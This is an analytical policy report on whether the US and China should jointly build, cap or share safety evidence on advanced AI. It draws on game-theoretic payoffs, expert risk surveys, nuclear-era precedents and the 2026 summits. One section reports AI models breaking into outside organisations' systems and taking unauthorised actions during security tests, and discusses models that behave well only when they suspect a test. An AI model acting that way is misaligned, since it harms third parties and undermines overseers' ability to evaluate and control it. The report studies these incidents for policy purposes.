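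Developers outside the project could race as well. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a joint facility, would let only that facility train models above a certain amount of computing power and bar everyone else through a global moratorium. Enforcing this monopoly would require much of the inspection that pooling was supposed to avoid compared with a cap, because somebody would have to check that nobody else was training such models.

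Many developers outside a joint project would also need to be restrained. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes would have enough computing power to compete today. The companies most able to compete are American and Chinese, so the two governments could prevent most of the competition from outside the project by restraining their own firms.

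### One Western project or one with China

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be better than several. Its best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. Some of its arguments would change if the project included the rival state.

| Argument about a single Western project | If China is a partner |
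|---|---|
| Western companies would stop racing each other | True only if they all join or stop |
| China might speed up in response | Mostly disappears, unless China keeps a secret project |
| Fear of losing to China would make it harder to pause | Weaker while the partnership lasts |
| Bureaucracy and lack of competition would slow innovation | Stronger, because two governments have to agree |
| Developers would no longer compete to be safer or expose each other's faults | Partly offset by suspicious colleagues from the other country |
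| Too few people would hold too much power | Each government could restrain the other, but together they could dominate everyone else |

Including China removes some of the main ways centralising might intensify the international race. It also makes it harder for an American president to use the project to seize power, because Chinese staff would probably notice. But other countries would have even less protection from the project than if the two powers were competing for their support.

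Forethought's conclusion also depends on its fairly low estimate of the danger from misalignment, below 10%. A government that thought the danger was much greater would care more about ending the race and less about the concentration of power.

### If a partner leaves

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that countries have left agreements before: the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. For a cap on AI training, Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving, which would give the other members time to respond. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

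Notice of withdrawal is much less useful in a joint project. A partner could copy the model before announcing its departure, and its researchers would take home everything they had learned. The United States would then have lost the option of developing AI alone with a research lead, even if it had done nothing wrong.

In the earlier example, the race risk is 30%, the joint risk is 15%, and a catastrophe is as bad for the leader as a safe win is good. Going alone is worth 0.288 to the leader and pooling is worth 0.360. If the partners separate before they have built superintelligence and start racing again, with the same knowledge and equal shares of their computing power, each has a 50% chance of winning. A race that ends safely is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the leader, compared with 0.84 before it shared anything.

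If such a close race raises the risk of catastrophe to 40%, the leader can expect 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.04 after a break-up. With *b* as the chance of a break-up, pooling is worth

(1 − *b*) × 0.360 + *b* × (−0.04) = 0.360 − 0.4*b*.

| Chance of a break-up | Value of pooling | Value of going alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.360 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.320 | 0.288 |
| 18% | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 30% | 0.240 | 0.288 |

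The leader should therefore pool development only if the chance of a break-up is below 18%. If the renewed race were no more dangerous than the original one, the limit would be 30%.

Mutual limits are easier to try because the leader keeps its models. If a cap collapsed immediately, the leader would be back in a race worth about 0.288. It could lose more if the cap lasted long enough for its rival to catch up, or for both countries to build up a lot of unused computing power.

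The leader can reduce its losses from a break-up by keeping the chips on its own territory and giving its partner access to them. If that left it with a 70% chance of winning the renewed race, it could accept a break-up risk of up to about 24%. But China would depend on machines that the United States could switch off, and an equal division of computing power is meant to prevent that kind of dependence.

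Forethought also suggests encrypting the weights of its allied project's model and dividing the key among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. With only two partners, each could hold half of the key, so neither could run the model alone. In a variant, Forethought would let each founding member destroy its own share of the chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. These measures could protect the weights and the computing power, but not what the researchers had learned. A divided key would also prevent either country from running its own version independently, as Goldstein and Salib intend.

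The leader gets some value from waiting, because it can go alone now and pool later but cannot do the reverse. The option to pool later is worth less if the rival is about to catch up. Waiting also uses up time in which both sides could have been more careful, and a rival that expects to catch up soon may no longer want to join.

### Sharing safety evidence alone

A leader could share its safety research and test results while keeping its models and most of its methods. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, and that it would make the first country to deploy a superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and common safety procedures the easiest places to start. Joint testing is riskier, because a test of whether a model can help build weapons may reveal military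 secrets. The Wire China proposes starting with a working group of experts on open-weight models, a step that would not need a treaty.

Such cooperation would leave the race in place, and Gan's model suggests that racing would offset some of the benefit. If safety research produced 25% more knowledge each month and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by going faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, to do nothing to slow the race, because it requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

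If every company devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk in a race would fall to about 54%, not far above the 47% under a common rule that delays everyone by up to a year. A joint project that could not delay for more than a year might therefore be little safer than a race with that much safety work. But sharing findings would not by itself persuade companies to devote that much computing power to safety.

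Safety evidence is also hard to separate from the rest of a company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in Planned Obsolescence in July 2026 for the "total research transparency" in Plan A, under which outsiders could see almost everything a company's own researchers see. When METR studied the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, it had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a danger that nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

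With full transparency, researchers could work out which practices were dangerous and see immediately whether a company was using them. Competitors would be especially good at this, because they have the expertise and a reason to look. The two countries would pool their findings and scrutinize each other's work without running a laboratory together.

Transparency might slow the race. In Gan's model, if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace set by a common rule. But this assumes that nobody keeps research private or publishes late, and that companies have similar computing power. The United States has far more computing power than China, so it could still use the same findings to pull ahead, and China would have a reason to hurry.

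Cotra accepts that full transparency would make the United States lose much of its lead. It would also be as irreversible as pooling. Cotra expects countries will probably have to settle for outside auditors, preferably ones who work inside the companies. If these auditors saw everything but published only their conclusions, the United States could keep its methods secret, but China would have to trust conclusions it could not check.

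## How hard alignment looks, and whether both governments believe it

Nobody can measure the race risk or the joint risk, so a government choosing between pooling and going alone has to act on its beliefs about them. Expert surveys and the behaviour of today's models can inform those beliefs, but this evidence leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and a rival may interpret it differently.

### What experts estimate

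*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents had to estimate | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
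|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances will cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances will cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control is the closest to misalignment. Its answers should be no higher than those to the first question, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Its median is 10%, compared with 5% for the first question, but this exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median doubled even though the share who gave at least 10% was only slightly higher, at 51% compared with 47%.

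Individual answers varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the first question, raised by some researchers' very high estimates. On a separate question, 68% of respondents thought that AI better than people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Almost half of this group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

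Only 15% of invited researchers took part, and worried people might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, but weaker evidence that 5% is right, because people who have barely thought about a danger have little basis for estimating it.

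In a survey, Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem as the worry that an advanced AI will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 57% of respondents rated this problem as harder than other problems in AI, though they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports newer forecasts, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly, and 10% if by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. These forecasts cover misuse and accidents as well as misalignment. They also don't show that a slowdown would cut the risk to a fifth, because in the slow scenario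 AI is only a capable assistant. An agreement that merely delayed superintelligence might reduce the risk by much less.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody did more to prevent them. But the study counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a threshold far below a disaster that would ruin both the United States and China.

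Some current and former researchers at the leading companies give far higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the closest to an estimate of race risk, since it assumes nobody slows down. None of the surveys asked how much safer a joint project would be, although the leader's decision depends on that too.

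Roussel and colleagues draw on surveys like these for the 15% risk in their model. They also argue that states increasingly perceive the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Public concern has grown, but the share of surveyed researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

### What the models of 2026 did

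A government that distrusts forecasts can look at how models behave. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing exercises that involved finding secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. According to TechSpot, the incidents involved only six runs. Most of the other runs may not have offered a real target, so the low rate may offer little reassurance.

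In September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to conceal anything.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards built into Anthropic's released models, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour.

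Such tests are hard to interpret because a model may act differently if it thinks its surroundings are not real. Anthropic's models may have been reckless partly because Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Another model might behave well only when it suspects a test, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at recognising one.

Some evidence is more encouraging. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic saw, at least once, the behaviour it most wants, in which a model recognises that a target is real and stops without being prompted. But Anthropic also warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison. They cannot show whether better training made the difference, and Washington cannot use them to judge whether Chinese developers are more careless than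 American ones.

Developers would have much better evidence of whether a model is aligned if they could inspect its goals directly, which is one aim of interpretability research. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 61% of respondents thought users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be unlikely to be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. If they are right, a government could not prove to its rival that a model is aligned by having the model explain itself.

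These failures show that training still produces behaviour that developers do not want, but they are better evidence about present training methods than about superintelligence. People discovered the failures and could respond to them, which they might be unable to do with a superintelligence, so methods that work now could fail then. However, Anthropic's models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and according to Constellation Research, neither the break-ins involving Anthropic's models nor those involving OpenAI's would have happened without prompting. An AI that overdoes its task is dangerous, but that does not mean it has lasting aims of its own.

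### What the two sides say about losing control

Both governments have acknowledged the general danger. In 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement limits what people may hand over to AI, but would do little about an AI that took control without permission.

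Chinese scholars have written about loss of control more directly. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), includes it among the dangers that cross borders. Xiao Qian reports that American and Chinese experts have discussed loss of control in unofficial talks for several years, and that many on both sides have similar worries. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

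But neither writer treats misalignment as an overriding danger. Xiao singles out cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sun lists loss of control alongside the problems that models make factual errors and are hard to interpret. Both want shared risk assessment and safety talks, but neither proposes building AI jointly. They are scholars, and their government may be more or less worried than they are.

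In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong argues that misaligned AI could threaten human survival and that this gives China and the United States a strong common interest. Wong describes a panel on Capitol Hill in April 2026 at which two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined American researchers to discuss the dangers of runaway AI. In a survey by AI Impacts, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median estimates of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment than respondents overall, which is slight evidence that concern is not limited to the West.

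American official statements are mixed. After meeting Xi in May 2026, President Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the renewed dialogue raised hopes of agreement on risks including AI models "going rogue". American officials wanted a working group with technical experts who had the authority to negotiate, but by September the two sides had squeezed AI into a meeting about trade and other issues.

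In a June executive order, the White House acknowledged national security risks from the most advanced models and preferred voluntary partnerships to compulsory approval. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order makes sense if the main danger is that foreigners will misuse a model or learn from it, but it does much less about a model that might escape its American developers' control. A government that mainly fears what its rival will do with AI has a reason to share less, even if it takes AI seriously.

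### When only one state is afraid

Two governments can agree about every incident and still disagree about the risk. Suppose both think the chance of catastrophe is 5% if alignment turns out to be easy and 50% if it turns out to be hard. The leader puts the chance that alignment is hard at 20%, so its overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 14%. The rival puts it at only 2%, so its overall estimate is 5.9%. An incident then occurs that both consider twice as likely if alignment is hard. The leader's overall estimate rises to 20%, but the rival's rises only to 6.8%.

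Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see the same danger and leave differing beliefs to later work, but their formulas can still show what happens when only the leader is afraid. In the earlier example, the leader would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice. Suppose the leader thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, while the rival thinks it would be only as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses and the rival races, the outcome the paper calls Subversion. The leader's chance of winning falls to 65%, and there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff, by its own values, is 0.50. If the rival shared its fear, both would pause and the leader's expected payoff would be 0.80.

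A leading state that fears misalignment might not pause. In the models where one state's restraint does not reduce the danger, it would race alongside a rival that was not afraid. Its fear would then make it want a deal more, but would not make one easier to get.

If only the rival is afraid, the leader sees little to gain by sharing. A leader that puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 1% would give up its advantage to remove at most one percentage point of risk. A frightened rival would also accept worse terms. In the earlier example, China refused a cap that kept it in second place because it put the risk in a race at only 20%. If it put that risk above about 32%, and still expected 5% under the cap, it would accept. The leader could then get mutual limits without sharing its model.

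The leader should still care what such a rival believes. A state that expects the leader's project to end in disaster for everyone has a reason to sabotage the project, even with no hope of winning the race itself. The leader could therefore benefit from reassuring that state about safety, even if the leader thinks the state's fears are foolish.

A serious accident might bring the two governments' beliefs closer together. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some forecasters expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything far worse happened. But the governments would have to agree on the cause. Xiao warns that malfunctions may become harder to distinguish from deliberate attacks, so if an American system escaped into Chinese networks, Beijing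 could see it as evidence of American hostility instead of the danger of misalignment.

### Making a warning believable

The leader in the example gains 0.30 if it can frighten its rival into pausing. This gives it a good reason to issue warnings, so the rival has good reason to doubt them. Even a leader that saw no danger and intended to race would benefit, because its chance of winning would rise from 80% to 89% if its rival paused.

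Five Chinese researchers apply this kind of suspicion to Anthropic in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They examine the company's call on 4 June for laboratories around the world to be able to slow down or pause together. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a sale of shares three days before the call, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the call. The researchers also cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They argue that a company doing this is less persuasive when it asks everyone to pause for safety.

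Many Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its own position. Sam Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Beijing can quote these criticisms to dismiss American warnings. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the criticisms don't show that the danger is imaginary.

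Disclosing incidents should help convince governments that alignment is hard, because it embarrasses the developer and gives outsiders something to check. But an account of a model breaking into three organisations also advertises how capable the model is. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, mocked Anthropic's disclosure as a boast that it had outdone OpenAI. Independent investigation makes a disclosure more useful. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. This should carry weight in Washington but will carry less in Beijing, where officials may see METR as one more American organisation.

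Joint tests would let the rival see the evidence for itself. Wong proposes a committee of officials and experts from both countries that would develop common measures of dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to people, and share warning signs found in particular models. Chinese scientists who found the same failures in Chinese models would probably persuade their government better than Americans could. Tests on the most advanced American models would be harder to arrange. An order like the Commerce Department's in June, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, would keep Chinese testers out.

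The leader can also show that it fears catastrophe by giving something up. Suppose that persuading the rival to slow down is worth 8 to a leader that truly fears catastrophe and 3 to one that only wants to protect its position. Either leader would give up 2 to pause, but only the frightened one would give up 5, so only the larger sacrifice is evidence of fear. By this standard, Amodei's proposal to slow down within the limits of the American lead is a weak signal, especially while the United States withholds chips to preserve that lead. The longer the lead, the less the leader loses from a short pause, and the less convincing the pause is.

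Even an expensive sacrifice may not convince a sceptic. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US Defense Department using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The Fudan University researchers see the dispute as part of Anthropic's branding. The dispute was also about the military's use of AI, so it provides little evidence of how much the company feared misalignment.

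An offer to pool development would be a much stronger signal, because a leader that was confident of winning and saw little danger would have no reason to give up half the prize. But the leader could not take its model back after handing it over, so it would need to be fairly sure that the danger was real and that it could trust its partner before using pooling to prove its sincerity.

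## What rival states have done when they faced a common danger

The United States offered to share dangerous technologies with its main rival, the Soviet Union, first atomic energy in 1946 and then missile defence in the 1980s. It has also sometimes helped rivals keep their nuclear weapons safe. How relevant these cases are to AI depends on what the two sides feared. Misalignment resembles an accident that would strike both, since neither wants it and each gains if the other is careful. It is much less like a deliberate attack, where the threatened state has good reason to keep its best technology from the likely attacker.

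### The atomic bomb in 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government knew the monopoly would not last. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the plan now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the government published that March.

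The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority rather than a ban that relied on inspectors alone. Plants that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, so under a ban a country with its own plants could switch quickly. Inspectors who only policed the plants would also soon know less than the engineers they were watching. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material and do all the research on nuclear explosives. Countries could keep safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

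The 1946 plan is the closest precedent for pooling. A joint body, the Authority, would have done the dangerous work, and its monopoly would have ended competition between countries, which is what Forethought wants from an international AGI project. But the plan would also have banned the main military use, so the Authority would not have given anyone a bomb, whereas Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would give each country its own version of the most powerful model.

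The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed most about the order of events. Under the American plan, the United States would first share enough scientific information for the talks to proceed. The Authority would then survey and take over uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union, and would get the American plants only later. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made the terms stricter by demanding guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working.

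Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, then work out controls afterwards. Only the United States had any to destroy. Soviet officials objected that Baruch's plan would open their territory and industry to a body in which America's friends had a majority, while the Americans kept their bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

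The order mattered because whichever side moved first bore the risk that the deal would collapse before the other side followed. Suppose a deal has four stages, the leader gives up its weapons only in the last one, and the deal has a 20% chance of collapsing in each of the first three. The rival opens its territory at the start but has only a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of reaching the stage at which the leader disarms. If the order were reversed, the leader would bear that risk.

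The plan might have failed even with a fairer sequence of steps. Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a Soviet bomb, and the Americans were also preparing for it to fail. They tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner.

When the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, both it and the United States were worried about deliberate nuclear attack. A state with its own bombs could hope to deter such an attack, so Stalin had some reason to refuse the plan. Owning a superintelligence would not protect a state from losing control of it, so the plan's failure is weak evidence that rivals would refuse to pool development against misalignment. They would still have to settle who goes first. The United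 States could hand over a copy of an AI model in an afternoon and never get it back, while China's promise to run no secret project would take years to test. An American president would probably want to hand over the model last, just as Baruch wanted the United States to keep its bombs until controls were in place.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first from behind such a shield and survive the retaliation. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, he offered to share the technology if the research succeeded. In a letter of July 1986 he proposed that a state wanting to deploy a shield after 1991 would first have to present a plan for sharing its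 benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks failed, either state could deploy a shield anyway.

Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he pointed out that the United States would not share even oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union. The summit collapsed when Gorbachev insisted on confining missile defense research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

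Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's offer to share his missile shield, even if Reagan was sincere. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before any shield was ready, and a later president might not honour the promise. Reagan also gave up nothing by making the offer, because there was no shield to hand over. Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose sharing the benefits of AI after a democratic coalition has won, and their plans have the same weakness.

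Reagan argued that a missile shield would protect both countries from dangers they shared, such as an accidental launch or a madman with a missile, and he compared it to the gas masks that armies kept after governments had banned poison gas. But Gorbachev judged the shield mainly by what it would do in a war between the two countries. When a technology protects both sides from accidents but can also give one an advantage over the other, the offer to share it has to be believable, and any promise to share the work of a joint AI laboratory would have to be believable for the same reason.

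### Helping a rival avoid accidents

Nuclear safety is the closest parallel to misalignment. If a Soviet officer had fired a missile without permission, or a faulty warhead had exploded in a crisis, the United States could have suffered too. It therefore had a selfish reason to make Soviet weapons safer.

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, studies when the United States helped other states secure their nuclear weapons. He compares its dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around the turn of the century, and Russia after the Cold War. One important technology was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials described the idea openly in the early 1960s, hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. The idea was easy to share because it was simple and revealed nothing about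 how to build a better bomb.

More advanced locks sit deep inside a warhead, so engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time to explain them properly, and they may reveal secrets about the weapon itself. Ding argues that this kind of help depends on trust between the two countries' technical experts. American and Russian weapons laboratories developed that trust in the 1990s and cooperated for years. The Clinton administration declined to share the locks with China, partly because it feared revealing too much about American weapons, and contacts between American and Chinese laboratories ended after American accusations of Chinese spying. Pakistan accepted American equipment and training after 2001, but its officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden off switch.

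AI safety research divides in a similar way. One country can publish a description of an incident or a testing procedure for another to use, as with the basic idea of a lock. A training technique that makes a model both safer and more capable, such as those Bucknall and colleagues discuss, is more like a lock that cannot be explained without explaining the warhead. Nobody yet has a way to align a superintelligence that is as dependable as the lock the nuclear engineers had to share.

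A shared fear of accidents also led to written commitments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war. Yet throughout, each country built its own weapons and kept their designs secret. The nuclear record gives good support for sharing safety techniques and warnings with a rival, but none for the idea that fear of accidents leads rivals to build the dangerous technology together.

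### Beijing and the AI companies in September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September talks as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

Amodei's first essay, which called for slowing AI and keeping chips from China, appeared less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Global Times gathered three researchers to criticise the essay. According to Stan, one of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepted the need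 for Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Another, Liu Shaoshan, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

These critics attacked the attempt to hold China back but did not dispute that people might lose control of AI. In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that cooperation on AI was increasingly needed. Beijing's response therefore shows how it is likely to treat a request to slow down that comes with tighter chip controls. It is poor evidence of how China would treat an offer to share the technology, because Amodei made no such offer.

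Other American executives called for cooperation without attaching the same demands. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that Elon Musk proposed that the two countries' leading companies test each other's models before release, and that Sam Altman said Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Musk's proposal would let competitors look for dangers that a model's developer had missed or ignored. But each company would still build its own models, and testing would show it how far its competitors had got. In some of the models of racing, that knowledge makes a close race more dangerous.

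### What the governments wrote and what they only said

At their September summit, the United States and China made two short commitments on AI. They would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, and they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate texts, which are almost identical. The American text promises the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text "in November". The American text also says "super intelligence" where the Chinese says "AI", but Trump uses that term for AI in general, so both texts describe a dialogue about ordinary AI. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments seventh.

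The American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The nuclear agreement of 1971 was much more specific, since it listed the kinds of event that required a warning.

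An undefined channel could still help stop Beijing from mistaking an escaped American model for an attack. But the American government would have to know about the escape and be willing to admit it. The channel also would not prevent the escape.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, reproduced in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi called on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to write an action plan for their countries' relationship as a whole. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

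Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Like Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, it would do little about an AI that had escaped control.

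| Subject | In both governments' published texts | Only in speech, or in one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Xi also wants the two countries to prevent misuse together |
| Incidents | Set up a communication channel | Bessent wants prompt warnings of serious incidents |
| Human control | Nothing specific | Xi wants AI always under human control |
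| Military use | Nothing specific | Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement |
| Joint development | Nothing | No proposal |

Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that it would be enough for the leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. The summit met that modest standard. The leaders may also have avoided AI because other subjects were easier. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was relatively simple compared with AI and chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump,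 Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), so the United States and its rivals can evidently still negotiate about nuclear danger, which they have known about for 80 years.

### Tighter controls on chips and technology

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced China could buy under licence. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

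These controls are better evidence of what the governments intend than their statements about cooperation, because they cost American companies sales and may cost Chinese companies foreign customers. A government preparing to divide its computing power equally with a rival would have little reason to accept those losses. The American controls would also make an offer to pool development harder to believe. Gorbachev doubted that the United States would share a missile shield when it withheld dairy machinery, and Xi could reasonably doubt that it would share its best model while withholding its best chips.

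The United States could instead be tightening the controls to have something to trade, as Salib recommends. But this strategy would require offering to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, and Bessent described no such offer. He said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. If China succeeds, threatening to withhold American chips will give the United States less leverage in later negotiations.

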